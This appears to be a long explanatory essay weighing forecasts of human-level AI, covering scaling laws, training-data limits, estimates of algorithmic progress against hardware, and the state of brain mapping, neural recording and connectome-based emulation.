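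Supporters can reply that none of these improvements required a theory of intelligence. Hoffmann and colleagues found a better recipe by training hundreds of models and measuring the results, much as Moravec had hoped faster computers would allow. Many improvements also have limited effects. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) cites studies in which most new techniques lowered the loss without changing the exponent, the rate at which further scaling reduces the loss.

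This is a good answer to the claim that understanding must come first, but it doesn't answer McCarthy, who said only that the existing ideas might be insufficient. The transformer and the methods for training deep networks did not exist in 1976, so no amount of hardware could have run them then.

### The supply of data

Scaling also needs more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model that used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs efficiently would have about 2 trillion parameters and train on 40 trillion tokens. A model trained at the same ratio with a hundred times the computing power would need ten times the text, or 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes less than three years. *Fast and Simplex* calls the supply of high-quality text an emerging bottleneck.

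A larger network cannot fully make up for too little text. The formula gives a loss of 1.892 for an infinitely large network trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens. A finite network could get below that with about a hundred times Chinchilla's computing power, if its size and the amount of text grew by the same factor.

The usual reply is that a machine can generate some of its own training data. Go programs did this by playing against themselves. Language models can attempt mathematical problems or write programs, and a computer can reward the attempts that pass a proof checker or a set of tests. OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when its pretraining loss barely changed, suggests that developers can improve their models a great deal without a better predictor of text. The approach is harder to use where no program can check the answer. It may take years, for example, to find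 out whether a business plan or a theory of history was any good.

### Whether the architecture lacks something

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they become. He thinks predicting text one token at a time does not give a machine the reliable model of the physical world that it needs to plan well. He wants machines to learn from video and other sensory data by predicting what will happen in abstract terms rather than in every detail.

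*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) offers some experimental support for such a limit. It reports that performance on certain knowledge-intensive tasks did not improve with scale even as the loss fell, and suggests that some capabilities may never emerge in this type of architecture. The results show that loss can fall without performance improving on every task. But tests on a limited set of models cannot show that a capability will never emerge, since it may appear at a different size or after different training.

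Supporters of scaling reply that language models keep improving. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on an index that combines many tests. Developers have also extended the original design by training models on images and teaching them to reason and use tools. Progress on tests makes an early dead end less likely, but models could still lack an ability that the tests do not measure.

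LeCun objects to a particular architecture and training objective. The machines he proposes would also get most of their abilities from training, so even if he is right about language models, that wouldn't support Kurzweil's original plan. Language models need a large amount of text, which is a reason to take him seriously. An architecture that learned as much from a billion words as current ones learn from a trillion would be a major discovery, and existing data centres could run it immediately.

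## Whether algorithms have improved as fast as hardware

Researchers compare progress in algorithms and hardware by working out how much computing the same task took in different years. In his 2011 reply to Paul Allen, Kurzweil cited one such comparison from a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers. It looked at linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest production schedule. One production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003.

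Eighty-two years is about 43 million minutes. The report credited a factor of about 1,000 to faster computers and about 43,000 to better algorithms, and the two multiply to 43 million. Over fifteen years, they give these yearly gains:

- Hardware: 1,000^(1/15) ≈ 1.6
- Algorithms: 43,000^(1/15) ≈ 2.0

The algorithms doubled in speed about once a year, and the computers about every eighteen months. Kurzweil's 2001 doubling time of six years does not contradict this, because it measured how fast people write software, not how fast the software runs.

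Kurzweil's example was exceptional. Results existed for many applications of linear programming, and he cited the one with the largest speed-up. Sorting, by contrast, is not 43,000 times faster than it was in the 1960s. Companies in many industries use linear programming for planning, but one case cannot show how fast algorithms usually improve.

### Surveys of many problems

In 2013 Katja Grace studied progress in six areas, including chess and Go programs, the factoring of large numbers and machine learning. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. That is a large contribution, but far smaller than in the linear-programming example.

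Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of MIT studied a much wider range of algorithms. Their paper, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), starts from the presidential advisers' claim that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. They used 57 textbooks and nearly 1,140 research papers to trace the history of 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for solving the same problem. According to VentureBeat's *Improved algorithms may be more important for AI performance than faster hardware*, the average family had eight algorithms, only a couple of which improved efficiency.

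About half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to be used in radically new ways. For problems of moderate size, Thompson and Sherry found that between 30% and 43% of the families had improved at least as fast as hardware. Kurzweil's example therefore belongs to a large minority. Algorithm Wiki's *Improvement Rankings*, from the same project, shows differences of several orders of magnitude among only four families, so a few cases are a poor basis for estimating the general rate.

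A better algorithm often slows the growth of work as a problem gets larger, so its advantage increases with the size of the problem. Suppose an old method needs n² steps for n items, and a new one needs n × log₂ n. The new method is about 100 times as fast for a thousand items, about 50,000 times as fast for a million, and more than 30 million times as fast for a billion. Timing the two methods only on short lists would therefore miss most of the improvement. Thompson said in MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?* that algorithms become substantially more important than hardware as problems reach billions of data points.

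### Image recognition and language models

Textbook algorithms mostly solve problems with exact definitions. For neural networks, researchers have to measure progress by experiment.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown tracked the computing needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won the image-recognition contest of 2012. By 2019, developers could train a network to that accuracy with 44 times less computing, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. Moore's law, usually stated as a doubling every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. The measured gain would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 of its 90 passes through the training pictures, when it had almost reached its final accuracy. OpenAI, which published the study, warned that it had few data points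 and that the trend might not hold for other tasks.

In the best-known estimate for language models, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) used records of hundreds of models and found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000, or about 2.5 times a year if spread evenly over the eleven years. Both rates are much faster than Moore's law.

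Ho, the estimate's lead author, has since acknowledged a weakness in it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he explains that his statistical model treated all developers at a given date as equally good, when some clearly had better methods and data. If those developers also had the biggest computers, the model could easily attribute the effect of one advantage to the other. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true rate could be much lower for this reason.

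### Gains that grow with the computer

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern Transformer, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing the altered network needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements had cut the computing needed by less than half. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together would make the modern network 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that the Transformer replaced, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Even after allowing for better data and other changes that they did not test, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models.

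They found most of the missing gain when they trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The gap widened because the Transformer's loss fell more steeply as computing grew.

Suppose the old method's loss, above the unavoidable minimum, falls in proportion to C^(−a) as computing C grows, and the new method's falls in proportion to C^(−b), with b larger than a. To reach the same loss as the old method does with computing C, the new method needs less computing by a factor that grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). If a/b is 0.8, a hundredfold increase in C makes this factor 2.5 times as large, even though neither method has changed. If a and b are equal, the factor is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found almost no difference in exponent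 between an early Transformer and a modern one, so the benefit of the many small improvements since 2017 seems not to grow with scale.

Extending the curves to the computing budgets of 2023, about 10²² FLOPs, gave them three factors:

| Change | Saving in computing at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's balance of model size and text to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
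| All the other improvements | 2.6 times |
| Total, before rounding the factors | 3,360 times |

The total gain is equivalent to a 2.1-fold improvement each year. The first two changes, which both save more in larger training runs, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total gain might be 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives in ten years. So whether language-model algorithms have improved faster than hardware depends on how much computation is used for training.

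These figures call for some caution because the largest networks in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI criticizes them for extrapolating "heroically" across five orders of magnitude. LSTMs also went out of fashion before anyone studied closely how to scale them, so a well-tuned LSTM might lag less. The total still differs from the 2024 estimate by a factor of 6.5. But the Chinchilla correction also mattered little until training runs became large, which supports the finding that some methods help more at larger scale.

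If that finding is right, nobody can cleanly divide progress between software and hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which developers switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, then spent seven years building larger but otherwise unchanged Transformers. If the advantage over an LSTM grew tenfold in that time, the usual method would show algorithmic progress of about 39% a year. Gundlach and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their own data, where one sequence of growing models gained about 63% a year in efficiency when measured against an LSTM but nothing when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

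Hardware statistics also hide improvements in software. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the extra traffic between them cuts the usable share of their peak speed from 60% to 40%. If its engineers restore that share to 60% with better code, an outsider will see only that the company has more computing power, though it couldn't have used much of that power without the new code.

Large computers also help researchers discover better algorithms. A technique that looks mediocre in a small model may work very well in a large one, and a developer of GPT-4.5 has remarked that many techniques that look good in small models do poorly in large ones. A shortage of computing power could therefore slow the search for algorithms as well as their use.

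### Two estimates from December 2025

The estimates so far stop in 2023 or earlier. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, brought the measurement closer to the present and replaced loss with performance on tests. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F in this way:

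C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the benefit of more computing and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models of different sizes that share methods and data. Ho and colleagues had enough information for only three such families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

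The estimate therefore depends entirely on twelve models. Llama 2 alone gives a yearly factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20 because its k is lower, so better methods must account for more of the progress. The full range is 1 to 50. The formula also assumes that k stays the same as methods improve, but the comparison of LSTMs and Transformers casts doubt on that.

On the central estimate, better methods account for about 0.3 of the roughly 0.55 units of capability that leading models gained each year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also reports that training computation grew fivefold a year, which adds 0.168 × ln(5), or 0.27 units, so methods and computing power contributed about equally. But most of the growth in computation came from larger budgets, not better chips. If computing per dollar rises by 30% a year, an Epoch AI figure cited in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress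 (v2)*, cheaper hardware alone would have contributed only 0.04 units.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated much higher rates. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, grouped language models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training computation than any earlier model. The computation needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold each year according to the median line, and nearly 60-fold according to an average weighted by his own judgement.

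| What researchers measured | Period | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | Various | 1.3 to 1.6 times |
| Image recognition at AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Language models, from historical records | 2012–2023 | 2.5 to 2.8 times |
| Language models, rebuilt from experiments | 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Language models, on a scale built from 38 benchmarks | To 2025 | 6 times (1 to 50) |
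| Language models, catching up with earlier ones | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

### Why the estimates disagree

The last two rows measure partly different things. Scher measured catch-up, which is how fast the computing power needed for an ability falls once some model has it. Ho and colleagues asked how much the leading models improve because of better methods, so the level of ability they study keeps rising.

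Matching an existing system is easier than advancing the frontier, because later developers know that the goal is possible and can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation. That figure excludes the computation used to train the teacher, and a developer with no teacher to copy cannot save computation this way. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, while Scher kept them because he reasoned that future developers will also have existing models to learn from. His choice suits estimates of how soon a powerful system will become cheap, but forecasting the first human-level system requires the rate of progress at the frontier.

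Catch-up estimates also depend heavily on which models happen to come first. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. Taken literally, that is a 244-million-fold gain a year (5¹²). Scher's own trend lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. In the discussion of the full version, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a critic suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the result. Scher removed them and still got 16-fold and 44-fold. The critic withdrew that point but still doubted the method. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the truth lay between 2 and 200. Ho's was 10-fold, with a range of 2 to 50, so their guesses are closer together than their headline numbers.

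Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the choice of benchmark. Scher's index includes tasks such as using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023, so newer models will look far more efficient at them. Developers may also train models towards popular tests, which raises scores more than ability.

Higher running costs offset some of the apparent saving in training. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one, released seven and a half months later, scored higher with an eleventh of the training computation. But it reasons at length before answering, and it produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. Scher estimates that this made the tests about eleven times as expensive to run.

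Beren Millidge argues, in an essay shared as *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gains that growth in computing power doesn't explain, because much of that progress comes from better training text. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested this in September 2026 for *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text, from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, then gave them mostly multiple-choice tests. Newer text reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

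The savings again overlapped, so using the newest text and the newest recipe together saved about 15-fold rather than 44-fold, which is only 1.57 times a year. Patel and Han offer reasons why this is so much lower than other estimates. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOPs, too few to show the benefit of some improvements. They also think better recipes mainly helped by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which a test on small models cannot detect. Clean text, however, may help small models more than large ones, so data's share of the gains could be smaller at the frontier.

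Better data still counts as progress in software, but that progress may not continue in the same way. Most of the collections Patel and Han compared are selections from the same archive of web pages, and choosing more carefully from a fixed archive can improve results only up to a limit.

### From cheaper results to human-level intelligence

All of these rates describe how quickly programs came to need less computation for tasks they could already do. In 1988 mathematicians knew what a solution to the production-planning problem would look like, and their software would have found it by 2070. Hernandez and Brown could track the computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy because AlexNet had already achieved it. No program has yet indisputably reached human-level intelligence, so there is no known starting amount of computation for the yearly gains to reduce.

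A forecaster has to guess how much computation human-level intelligence would require. Suppose current methods would produce it with 10³⁰ FLOPs, about 2,000 times the training computation of Grok 4. If training budgets provide five times as much computing each year and better methods make it three times as effective, the effective amount grows fifteenfold a year and covers the gap in about three years. If the requirement were 10³⁶ FLOPs, a million times larger, it would take about eight years, provided that anyone could pay for such growth. Exponential growth thus reduces the effect of a wrong estimate on the forecast date, as it does with estimates of the brain's capacity. It does not address McCarthy's worry that current methods might never produce human-level intelligence, however much computation they use.

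Multiplying the two rates may also count some progress twice. If part of the threefold gain comes from the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, a developer who already uses Transformers does not get that part.

The rates also don't fully capture changes such as teaching models to reason at length. Ho and a colleague equated early reasoning models with a tenfold increase in pretraining computation on certain tests, but this is a rather artificial way to describe a model that can solve problems its predecessors could not. Reasoning training would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2, so this advance also depended on larger computers.

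Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a single invention, the Transformer, supplied 72% of the logarithmic gain between 2012 and 2023. Anyone who extends the average rate into the future assumes that inventions of that size will arrive often enough to sustain it, perhaps with the help of AI systems that do research. One such invention in eleven years is too little evidence to estimate how often they occur.

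## How much of any brain has been mapped and recorded

Kurzweil's original plan also depended on progress in brain scanning. He claimed a yearly doubling, which would be a gain of about a thousandfold per decade. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that neuroscientists' ability to acquire data has grown only about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, doubling roughly every four years. By late 2026 researchers had complete wiring diagrams of worms and fruit flies, an unfinished one of a young fish, and images of about a millionth of a human brain. They had made less progress in recording neurons' activity than in mapping their connections.

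### From tissue to wiring diagram

To make a connectome, researchers soak a dead brain in chemicals that preserve its structure, then cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The slices have to be this thin because the finest axons are too small to see with an ordinary microscope. An electron microscope photographs each slice, and software aligns the images into a three-dimensional stack, then traces the cells and marks the synapses.

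The largest human sample is a piece of temporal cortex, from the side of the brain, that surgeons removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. According to Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created*, a machine with a diamond knife cut it into 5,019 slices about 30 nanometres thick, and researchers spent a year photographing them. The slices would stack only 0.15 millimetres high, so the sample was a broad, thin wedge.

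Tracing is the hardest step. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes one of Google's programs, a flood-filling network, which starts from a single pixel and finds all the other pixels that belong to the same object. Such programs sometimes split one neuron into several pieces or merge pieces of different neurons. An axon that runs straight through the stack for a millimetre crosses about 33,000 slices of 30 nanometres, and one wrong step attaches everything beyond it to the wrong cell. Even a very accurate program can therefore get many connections wrong.

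In proofreading, people add the missing pieces and cut off the ones that don't belong. They need to check the long, thin axons especially carefully, because these carry signals to distant cells.

### The maps so far

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map that shows synapses | Share of brain volume | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system | 100% | Complete |
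| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain; 166,000 with the nerve cord | Brain and nerve cord | 100% | Complete |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain | 100% | Under way |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of visual cortex | 0.2% | A small fraction of the neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | 0.00008% | 104 neurons |

A team led by John White published the first such map, of the worm's wiring, in 1986 after about fifteen years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and couldn't handle the job, so they traced neurons with coloured pens on printed photographs. They also had to combine images from several animals. Researchers have since mapped the brains of about ten worms and found, as Zanichelli and colleagues report, that 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ from one worm to another, even though mostly the same neurons touch. A single connectome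 therefore includes both features shared by the species and features peculiar to one animal, and telling them apart takes several maps.

Software has greatly reduced the labour of mapping a fly's brain. Gerry Rubin of the Janelia Research Campus estimated that tracing every connection by hand would take 250 people two decades, or 5,000 person-years, according to HHMI, the medical institute that runs Janelia. After another team imaged a whole adult fly brain in 2018, people spent an average of 11.2 hours tracing each of the first 120 neurons. The FlyWire project, which published its map of a female fly's brain in 2024, needed about 33 person-years of proofreading for some 140,000 neurons. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is less than half an hour per neuron.

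A map of one male fly's nervous system followed, first as a preprint in 2025 and then in the journal *Cell* on 3 September 2026. Januszewski and Jain describe it as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. It includes the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes or antennae to the neurons that control the body. They have also released a map of a female's brain and nerve cord, so they can compare the sexes. For example, one type of neuron has two extra branches in the male.

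The male map has two and a half times as many synapses as the 2024 female brain map but only about a fifth more neurons. The nerve cord cannot plausibly account for all the extra synapses. Some of the excess probably comes from how each team imaged and counted synapses, which is a reason to be careful with any model that treats the counts as exact.

No one has yet fully proofread a map of a whole vertebrate brain. The larval zebrafish map is the closest to completion. A team published images of a whole larval brain in 2022, and software has since traced its neurons and detected its synapses, but people are still correcting the result. Google has released a preliminary dataset that combines the wiring and the recorded activity of one larva. According to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, scientists also hope to map *Danionella*, a fish whose brain is small even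 in adulthood.

Only fragments of mammalian brains have been mapped. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software. The researchers had previously recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same region while the mouse watched videos. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the project's main paper, reports 1,046,656 proofreading edits up to September 2024. By then, only about 1,500 neurons, little more than 1% of the total, had been comprehensively traced. That is roughly 700 edits for each traced neuron, although some of the edits corrected other cells.

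The human sample is even less finished. Researchers at Harvard and Google found about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it, according to the abstract reproduced in AIwire (2024). About 16,000 of the cells are neurons, and people have fully proofread 104 of them. Most of the connections that a neuron received were weak, but, unexpectedly, a few axons made up to 50 synapses with the same cell. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake predicts such discoveries.

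Published estimates of how much of the brain the sample represents do not agree. Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.00007% in one place and 0.000001% in another. The calculation is simple. PetaPixel's *Groundbreaking Images Reveal the Human Brain at Nanoscale Resolution* (2024) puts the average adult brain at 1,200 cubic centimetres, or 1.2 million cubic millimetres:

1 ÷ 1,200,000 ≈ 0.00000083 = 0.000083%

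The first of the two percentages is about right, and the second is about 80 times too small. By number of neurons, the share is only 0.000019%, because most human neurons are in the cerebellum and the cortex has fewer neurons per cubic millimetre. The 104 proofread neurons are about one in 800 million of the neurons in a human brain.

### Storage and cost

The storage that a map needs depends on volume and resolution. If each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) is 10 nanometres on a side, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ of them. At two bytes per voxel, that is 2 petabytes, or 2 million gigabytes. The actual human sample took 1.4 petabytes. The same rule gives:

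- 80 terabytes for a fly brain of 0.04 mm³
- 1 exabyte (1,000 petabytes) for a mouse brain of about 500 mm³
- 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 million petabytes) for a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues cite compression methods that shrink the data by a factor of up to 128, which would reduce the total for a human brain to about 19 exabytes.

They also estimate that the full cost of reconstructing a neuron, from preparing the tissue to proofreading, has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work, in 2025 dollars. That 165-fold fall took nearly four decades, so the cost halved about every five years. At Kurzweil's rate of one halving a year, it would have taken less than eight years.

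At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Those figures may be too low, because mammals' neurons take up more room than those of a larval zebrafish. Brain volume divided by the number of neurons is about 800 cubic micrometres in a larval zebrafish, 7,000 in a mouse and 14,000 in a human (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). A larger neuron takes more images to cover and has longer branches to check.

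In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published a more detailed estimate for the mouse. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives the main figures. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, cost $200–300 million and produce about 500 petabytes of data. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years.

E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, adapted these figures and added about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons by computer. Proofreading would still account for roughly nine-tenths of the total. The adapted figures are not quite consistent, since they put proofreading at $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, or $14–30 billion, but give the same total of $7–21 billion. The estimate is best read as an order of magnitude, but it does show that a cheaper method would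 make the most difference in proofreading.

### Attempts to make proofreading cheaper

The Asimov Press essay argues that three recent advances could bring a complete mouse map down to about five years and $100 million.

The first is expansion microscopy, in which researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the molecules apart while keeping their arrangement. Details that were too close together to see with a light microscope then become visible. The technique can enlarge tissue about twentyfold in each direction. Researchers can also label particular proteins, such as those at excitatory synapses, which are barely distinguishable in electron microscope images.

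The second is E11 Bio's system of protein barcodes, PRISM. It uses 18 proteins that fill a cell and that researchers can tell apart using antibodies. The gene for each protein is put into a virus. When researchers inject a mixture of the viruses into a mouse's brain, each neuron picks up a random selection and produces those proteins throughout its branches. Because each protein is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 possible barcodes. Two nearby fragments with the same barcode probably belong to the same neuron, even if the slice between them is missing.

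*E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. The researchers expanded the tissue fivefold and read the barcodes in seven rounds of staining. With the barcodes, software could trace a labelled neuron eight times as far without an error. This is a promising result from the method's own developers, but the sample was only 0.01 mm³, about a fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain, and the gain applies only to neurons that the viruses reached. In a whole mouse brain, about 270 neurons on average would share each barcode, so the software would also have to use location to tell them apart.

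The third advance is Google's PATHFINDER, a program that generates possible ways to join fragments and checks whether the resulting shape looks like a real neuron. In *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, Januszewski, Templier and colleagues tested it on axons in a volume of mouse cortex. Its error rate was about a tenth of the previous best, and they calculate that people could proofread up to 84 times as fast as earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain assumed.

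Even these gains may not be enough for the $100 million claim. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading cost by 84 leaves between $83 million and $250 million, before anyone has paid for imaging. Two other figures allow a check on how much human work would remain:

- The Asimov Press essay says that PATHFINDER can proofread 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If this is the rate for one person using the program, a mouse brain of 500 mm³ would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years.
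- Google Research found that training the software on artificial neuron shapes as well as real ones reduced its errors by 4.4%, which would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. If the work falls in proportion to the errors, the total is about 3,600 person-years.

The two agree closely. A five-year project would need more than 700 full-time proofreaders, and $100 million would pay each of them less than $28,000 a year, with nothing left for microscopes. The claim is plausible only if barcodes or better software remove much of the remaining work. That could happen, since barcodes and PATHFINDER use different information and might work well together, but nobody has shown this on a large volume. The new price is still much closer than $7–21 billion to what the evidence supports.

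Researchers are also automating more of the corrections by training software on past ones. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a model trained on proofreaders' decisions. On the male fly's data, it could obtain 90% of the value of a guided proofreading process with less work. Brown, Farkas and colleagues released more than 716,000 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps in *ConnectomeBench2* (2026), so that others can train and compare such models. They still call proofreading the rate-limiting step, and Januszewski and Jain say that checking and annotating even a fly brain currently takes years of human effort.

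Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* describes Connectome-seq, a method that maps connections without tracing neurons. Each neuron makes its own RNA barcode, and special proteins carry copies of it to the cell's synapses. Researchers then separate out the synapses and sequence the RNA. Two barcodes at the same synapse identify a connected pair. The method has mapped more than 1,000 neurons in a mouse circuit. It shows which neurons connect, but not the shape of the cells or where on a branch each synapse sits.

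### Recording neurons at work

Researchers have three main ways of recording single neurons in a living animal.

**Calcium imaging** covers the most neurons. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so researchers genetically modify neurons to produce a protein that glows more brightly when calcium binds to it, and film the flashes through a microscope. In mice, this has captured about a million neurons at once, all in the cortex. But calcium levels change more slowly than voltage, and a microscope that covers a large volume often takes only 1 to 30 images a second, so several spikes in quick succession can look like a single flash.

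**Voltage imaging** uses proteins whose brightness changes with the voltage across a neuron's membrane, so it can show individual spikes, but the signals are faint and the recordings are short. One team filmed roughly 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish at more than 200 images a second, but the data came from only one fish.

**Electrodes** detect spikes directly and time them to within a millisecond. A modern probe is a thin needle with many recording sites that can follow hundreds to a few thousand neurons at a time, but only those near the needle's path.

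All three mainly measure electrical activity or its immediate effects. They don't show most of the chemical signals that alter how neurons behave. A worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein fragments that carry signals between cells, sometimes without a synapse. Researchers have built sensors for several common transmitters, such as dopamine, but for very few of the hundreds of other signals.

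Zanichelli and colleagues report that, by 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution. Recordings came closest in larval zebrafish, at about 80%, and worms, at about half. The worm figure is surprisingly low for an animal with 300 neurons and a complete map. Worms bend as they crawl, which makes it hard for software to track which glowing dot is which neuron. In one large study, researchers filmed about 150 head neurons in each of about 60 worms, for 16 minutes per worm.

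The whole brain of an adult fly is hard to film because the air-filled tubes that carry oxygen through it scatter light. One team removed the tubes surgically and filmed the whole brain 28 times a second. But each point in their images was about 10 micrometres deep, and most cell bodies in the central brain are 2 to 6 micrometres across, so the images often blurred neighbouring cells together.

Counting neurons alone makes the calcium recordings look more complete than they are. Zanichelli and colleagues also compare recordings by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of measurements of each neuron per second, capped at 200. For a zebrafish larva with 100,000 neurons, the maximum is 20 million measurements a second. A calcium recording that measures 70,000 neurons once a second reaches 0.35% of that. The voltage recording covers less than half as many neurons but reaches at least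 25%. By this measure, the best recordings have improved about a hundredfold since 2008. That is faster than mapping costs have fallen, but it is still only one doubling every two and a half years.

Recordings are also brief. The zebrafish data that many modellers now use cover about two hours of one fish's life, with its head held still in a gel. The data leave out hunting, social behaviour and most learning.

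### Why living mammals are harder to measure

Researchers can map a larger dead brain by spending more time and money. Fixed tissue doesn't change, so they can cut it up, swell it and photograph each piece over several years. Twenty microscopes can work on twenty slices at once. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore consider mapping a mammal's brain technically difficult but not fundamentally limited, unlike recording all its neurons.

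Depth is one limit on recording a living brain with light, because brain tissue scatters it. Two-photon microscopes, which use infrared light to image deeper than ordinary microscopes, reach about 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres into a mouse's brain. A cube with the volume of that brain would be about 8 millimetres on a side, and one with the volume of a human brain about 106 millimetres. Zebrafish larvae are good subjects because they are transparent and their brains are less than a millimetre long. Depth hardly matters for mapping, because the brain is cut into slices and every part ends up on the surface of one.

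Speed also limits recording. Measuring all 70 million neurons of a mouse 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements every second. A single laser beam that scanned them one at a time would have about 70 picoseconds for each, but a fluorescent protein typically takes a few nanoseconds, dozens of times longer, to give off its light. Many beams would have to work at once, and each would heat the living tissue. Researchers can't avoid this by recording different regions on different days, because the animal will not repeat the same pattern of activity.

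Electrodes can reach deep regions, but each one displaces and damages some of the tissue it passes through, so surgeons cannot cover the whole brain with them. Researchers can normally place electrodes inside a human brain only when a patient needs them for treatment, such as locating the source of epileptic seizures. Each electrode samples a tiny volume that doctors chose for clinical reasons.

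## Whether a mapped brain can be turned into a working model

Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has turned it into an emulation that neuroscientists generally accept. Schons notes that sceptics often ask how anyone can hope to model a larger brain if nobody has successfully modelled the worm's 300 neurons after so long. Kurzweil claimed that models ran only slightly behind scans, but for the worm the delay has now reached forty years.

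### What the worm's map leaves out

Modellers store a connectome as a matrix, a table in which each entry is the number of synapses from one neuron to another. For 300 neurons, the table has 90,000 entries, most of them zero. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, lists what such a table omits, including the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Because of these gaps, the same table is compatible with many different patterns of activity, which is known as the structure-to-function problem.

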